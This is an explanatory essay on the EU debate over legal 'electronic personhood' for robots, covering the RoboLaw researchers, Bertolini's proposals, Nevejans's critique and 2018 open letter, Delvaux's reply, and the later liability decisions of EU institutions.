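### RoboLaw's researchers after the vote

Five weeks after the plenary vote, six of the project's researchers, including Bertolini and Palmerini, published the project's main conclusions in an article, *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017). They wrote that regulation is aimed at the people who design, build or work with robots, and that this would remain so at least until robots acquired the legal capacity to act. They said, without recommending it, that this "may occur somewhere in the longer term". They commented on other parts of the committee's report, such as its use of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but did not discuss electronic personhood.

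The 2014 briefing argued that the case for changing the liability rules depends on a policy decision about whether society wants the robot, not on its autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with Delvaux's recitals.

Leenes and colleagues also questioned the legal distinction between persons and things, but in relation to people with implants. Neil Harbisson, for example, has an antenna attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. They argued that once such a device is part of the body, the law should protect it as it protects the body, for instance against searches. Harbisson would hold these rights as a person, and the antenna would have none of its own.

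Bertolini addressed electronic personhood in *The legal issues of robotics*, a Robohub position paper of 6 April 2017. He called legal personality for robots a "possible non-issue". He saw no reasonable basis in technology, philosophy or law for the argument that robots deserve the status because of what they are, but thought it might be worth discussing in some cases purely as a legal tool, like the personality that companies have.

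He placed the resolution in the second group. In his view, the Parliament's notion was "purely functional" and would make it easier to register, insure and manage some devices, especially AI without a body.

This reading is fair to what an electronic person would do under paragraph 59(f), which is to pay for damage, but it fits less well with how the Parliament would choose the robots. The paragraph refers to "the most sophisticated autonomous robots", and recital AC still treats autonomy as raising the question of what robots are. A purely functional test would select the machines that leave victims without compensation, and some of those might be quite simple. Bertolini's main example does not fit the text well either, since the resolution's definition of a smart robot requires at least a minor physical support.

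## The 2018 open letter against electronic personhood and what followed

Before the Parliament voted, its Legal Affairs Committee asked Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, to assess Delvaux's draft. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) advised members to disregard legal personality for robots, which she called "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Members kept the clause on electronic personhood anyway, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out in its report on the resolution. Fourteen months after the vote, Nevejans took her objections to the Commission in an open letter with more than 150 signatures.

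### Nevejans's study for the committee

Nevejans distinguished two reasons for treating something as a legal person. The first is that it resembles a human being, which is the argument people make for animals that can suffer. She acknowledged that Delvaux had not claimed this for robots. The second is practical, as with companies, but a company can act in law only because people act on its behalf.

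This left Delvaux with a dilemma. Either a human being acts for the robot, which makes the electronic person an elaborate, useless fiction, or the robot has to take part in legal life by itself. Nevejans thought a machine without consciousness or a will could not do that, certainly not within the 10 to 15 years Delvaux wanted the new law to cover. She believed the draft leaned towards the second option, because Delvaux had written about holding a machine responsible for its own acts.

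She also warned that the status would bring rights with it. In her examples, a robot might refuse to cross dangerous ground, a farm robot might demand leave, and a care robot might demand a salary before looking after anyone. She based the salary example on the payments for a robot's services in Delvaux's draft. Bertolini's 2014 proposal also included such payments, but there they work more like a taxi fare than a wage.

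Nevejans did not object to new liability rules. She found Delvaux's proposal for strict liability "very interesting" and thought that insurance, perhaps combined with a fund, would compensate victims far better than electronic personhood. She accepted that the cause of an accident may be hard to establish when a robot learns by itself. But she wanted to ban the expression "robots' liability" because she believed only a human being should be liable.

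The Parliament then removed the wording on a robot's rights and on its own responsibility, both of which she had criticised. Her criticism may have persuaded members, or they may have had the same doubts independently.

### The open letter and its signatories

*Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a post on Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog, says Nevejans wrote the open letter in March 2018, while TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) dates it to 5 April. The letter became widely known on 11 April, when Delcker (2018) reported on it for Politico in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*.

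Nevejans addressed the open letter to the Commission because she feared that its first communication on AI and robotics, which officials were then drafting, "could include a legal personality for autonomous robots". She explained this in her call for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (Nevejans, 2018), but gave no evidence that officials were planning it.

The call mentions more than 100 signatories. Delcker counted 156, from 14 countries, and two days later Hansens gave 162 in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human*. The number had reached 220 when the French magazine UP' published the text, and 257 by 8 June, according to RENFORCE Blog. People could sign on a website, subject to moderation, so the total shows support for the letter but not the views of experts in general.

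The signatories included researchers, business leaders, lawyers, ethicists, health specialists and politicians, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. They included Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, and Raja Chatila, a former president of the robotics society of the engineering association IEEE. Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots in Bristol, told TechSPARK that she signed because she wanted principles for governing AI "rather than give AI a legal status".

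It is unclear whether anyone from RoboLaw signed. Delvaux remarked that some signatories had contributed to the work leading up to her report, which could refer equally to RoboLaw members or to Nevejans. Bertolini is an unlikely signatory, since he still defended a limited form of legal personality two years later.

### What the signatories argued

The signatories supported European rules for robots and AI but objected to paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, the clause on electronic persons. They wrongly treated the clause as a recommendation to create that legal status.

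They first argued that the case for electronic persons relied on the false claim that nobody could prove liability for damage by autonomous robots. In the English text quoted by Gizmodo, they blamed this claim on people who overrate what today's best robots can do, who barely understand how machines learn or why they can be unpredictable, and whose picture of robots comes from science fiction and sensational news. Nevejans had been less confident in 2016, when she expected real difficulties in tracing the cause of some accidents.

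The rest of the case was legal. The signatories went through three existing models and rejected each, in the text that appears in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*:

- **The natural person.** A robot with this status would have human rights, such as the rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and that would conflict with the rights of people.
- **The company.** A company has human beings behind it who represent and direct it, and a robot does not.
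- **The trust.** In a trust, one person, the trustee, manages property for the benefit of another. The signatories found this arrangement too complex, and it would still need a human trustee and leave the question of liability open.

Critics made the best-known objection, that manufacturers would escape responsibility, in the press rather than in the open letter. Nevejans told Delcker that legal personality would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Sharkey called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility".

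### How the arguments apply to Bertolini's proposal

Bertolini's robot, described in a briefing in the European Parliament's *Regulating Robotics* (2014), is a useful test for these arguments because it has capital, an owner who may take dividends, and a duty to pay for damage, all without having or needing a mind.

The argument about human rights does not apply to Bertolini's proposal, since the law lets companies own money and owe damages without giving them a right to citizenship. Nevejans's points about consciousness do not apply to it either. James Hughes, a sociologist at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, told Gizmodo that the human rights argument was circular, since it amounts to the claim that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. He agreed with the signatories that no current robot deserves rights but objected to ruling out rights for future robots.

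The argument about robots' capabilities affects part of Bertolini's case. Bertolini was partly concerned with accidents that nobody could have foreseen. If robots are more predictable than the Parliament believed, such accidents will be rare. Even if they are common, the law has dealt with unpredictable behaviour before. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at Harvard who did not sign, told Gizmodo that cats also make autonomous decisions, "but we do not hold the cat legally responsible". Bertolini's other reasons, such as making it easier to sell shares in a robot, don't depend on robots being unpredictable.

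The signatories' argument about companies was wrong about his version, because whoever provides the money is a human being behind the robot. But the briefing does not explain who would hire the robot's lawyer, accept a settlement or add capital when it runs low.

In her dilemma, Nevejans also concluded too quickly that the status would be pointless if a human being stood behind the robot. Companies have people behind them too, and they are still useful because they limit what the owners can lose. The better objection, which Bertolini had conceded, is that insurance can do much the same job.

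The signatories' objections to treating robots like companies or trusts seem to be in tension. They rejected the company model because a robot has no human being behind it, and the trust model partly because it would still require one. Together, these objections might defeat a plan to remove people altogether, but Bertolini had no such plan.

The worry about manufacturers is the most serious for him because one of his stated aims was to shield the people behind the robot. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 care robots and could fit each with a better sensor for €300. In this invented example, the sensors would cost €300,000 in total and prevent ten accidents that each do €80,000 of damage. If the manufacturer has to pay for all the damage, it fits the sensors, because spending €300,000 saves it €800,000. If it only has to give each robot €20,000 of capital, the ten accidents cost it at most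 €200,000, so leaving the sensors out is cheaper and the victims bear the other €600,000.

A legislator could require €80,000 of capital per robot, but that would tie up €80 million to cover €800,000 of damage. An insurer could cover the same accidents for about €800 per robot plus its own costs, and offer a discount for the sensor. Bertolini proposed addressing the safety problem with mandatory technical standards, which could require the sensor. Such standards work for dangers the standards bodies already know about.

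If users have to buy insurance, the cost may fall on elderly or disabled people who need special protection, a drawback the European Parliament's briefing also mentions. A legislator could instead require the manufacturer or the care provider to pay the premium.

At a seminar in Utrecht on 28 May 2018, prompted by the open letter, Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots any form of legal personality, RENFORCE Blog reported. The EU can harmonise national laws when the internal market requires it, but an entirely new civil law regime for robots would be difficult to achieve on that basis. However, the EU has created new kinds of legal person before. Bertolini's 2020 study gives the example of the European Cooperative Society, which the EU introduced in 2003.

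### Delvaux's reply

Delvaux answered in a press release on 13 April 2018. According to Hansens, she said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She accused the experts of reading only part of her report. She added that she preferred the risk management approach in paragraph 53 to a legal status.

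She was right about what the Parliament had asked for. Some of the press had also misunderstood it. Gizmodo described the idea as part of "a proposed EU law", but no such proposal existed. Her account of her own preference fits less well with her draft of May 2016, which made strict liability the rule and contained the stronger version of electronic personhood. She may have changed her mind after writing it.

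Delvaux was less defensive in her comments to Delcker. She was not sure that legal personality was a good idea, but she was "more and more convinced" that existing law could not deal with machines that learn, and she wanted to keep every option open. She had mainly wanted to start a public debate. Six days later, the headline of a Leaders League interview, *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), quoted her as ruling out that a robot should be "treated like a human being".

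Electronic personhood also had defenders outside the Parliament. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that making the manufacturer or owner liable would no longer work once machines were fully autonomous. She wanted robots to have a personality "like companies have", and added that this did not mean a robot could marry another robot. Her proposal is close to Bertolini's comparison with companies, but she based it on the robots' autonomy, which he had rejected as a basis for the status.

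### Bertolini's position in 2020

Bertolini returned to electronic personhood in his July 2020 study for the Legal Affairs Committee. By then he agreed with the signatories that existing law can always, at least in theory, identify a human responsible for damage caused by a machine. But finding that person may take a long and expensive lawsuit. He still saw nothing in the nature of these machines that would justify personhood.

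He still did not rule out legal personality as a practical tool. His main example was an accident in which the designer, the software supplier, the data provider and the owner might all have played a part, and the victim might not be able to find out whose mistake caused it. If those parties all contributed to one legal entity, the victim could claim from it, and they could divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The entity would rely on insurance so that it could pay, which is an improvement on the 2014 version.

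Another example was high-speed trading software. A company-like status would require registration, so regulators could see who had a financial interest in each program. This example has little to do with the care robots he started with.

Bertolini also discussed the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern's argument about limited liability companies, a flexible form of company in the United States. A founder could set one up, write into its rules that an algorithm makes the decisions, and then leave. Some states' laws may allow such a company to continue without any members. If Bayern is right, the signatories were too sure that a company always has people behind it. But his example also strengthens their concern about responsibility, because nobody would be left to add money if the company could not pay.

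He pointed out that manufacturers often already limit their potential losses by creating a separate company for a new product. Electronic personhood would therefore not introduce this risk, though it might make it more common.

He nonetheless said the Parliament's 2017 position could be criticised as "excessive and redundant", since the businesses that make and run these systems are mostly companies themselves. He preferred other legal tools for most existing applications, and perhaps all. His first choice was to make one clearly identified party strictly liable.

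### What the EU institutions decided

The Commission's communication on AI, published on 25 April 2018, contained no plan for electronic persons. Nevejans had asked for this outcome, but it is weak evidence that the open letter influenced the Commission. The letter had been public for only about two weeks, and the Commission had shown no sign of adopting the idea in the fourteen months since the resolution.

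In 2019, the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies concluded that there was "currently no need" to give such technologies legal personality. It reasoned that even when a fully autonomous system causes harm, the risk generally belongs to people or existing companies. This resembles the signatories' claim that liability can be proved, but lawyers could have reached the same conclusion independently. In a response to an EU consultation, the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, also rejected legal personality for robots, at least for the next 10 to 15 years.

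Bertolini thought the expert group had judged the question too abstractly, without looking at particular kinds of machine. He also noticed that the group had proposed something similar to his own shared entity. Under its plan, a victim who cannot show which part of a system failed could treat the firms that jointly supply it as a unit. This would give her most of the benefit he wanted from electronic personhood without creating a new legal person.

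The Parliament dropped the idea of electronic personhood in its resolution of 20 October 2020 on civil liability for AI. It considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, deploying or interfering with them. But it kept limits on compensation. The draft that Bertolini examined in July 2020 capped payments for high-risk systems at €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for damage to property. Whether or not AI systems had legal personality, victims of a very large accident could still be left without full compensation.

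The best documented link to Nevejans is the citation in this resolution's draft, but it is to her 2016 study, not the open letter. That study had failed to stop the clause the first time. The effects people directly attributed to the letter are smaller: Delvaux's press release, the Utrecht seminar, and the seminar blogger's decision to sign after attending. Press coverage was wide and mostly critical, so the letter may also have made electronic personhood politically unattractive, but that is harder to prove.

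### The debate since 2020

An Italian legal article, *Intelligenza artificiale, personalità e responsabilità extracontrattuale*, says that the EU institutions "subsequently abandoned" the 2017 idea, but academics continued to debate it. Novelli, in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, argues for legal personality based on its usefulness in civil law, as Bertolini had. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against personhood for AI, discusses both the 2017 clause and the open letter, and says that the controversy produced "a small industry of think-pieces".

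A more recent article in an Italian law journal, *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (2025), traces how the concept of a legal person has become more nuanced as society and technology have changed. The law on AI does not reflect this change, and even the most advanced systems have no special legal status.

In 2025, Bertolini proposed to the Legal Affairs Committee that a single operator be strictly liable, which would not require creating an electronic person. The victim would have one defendant, as with his electronic person, but that defendant would be an existing person or company.
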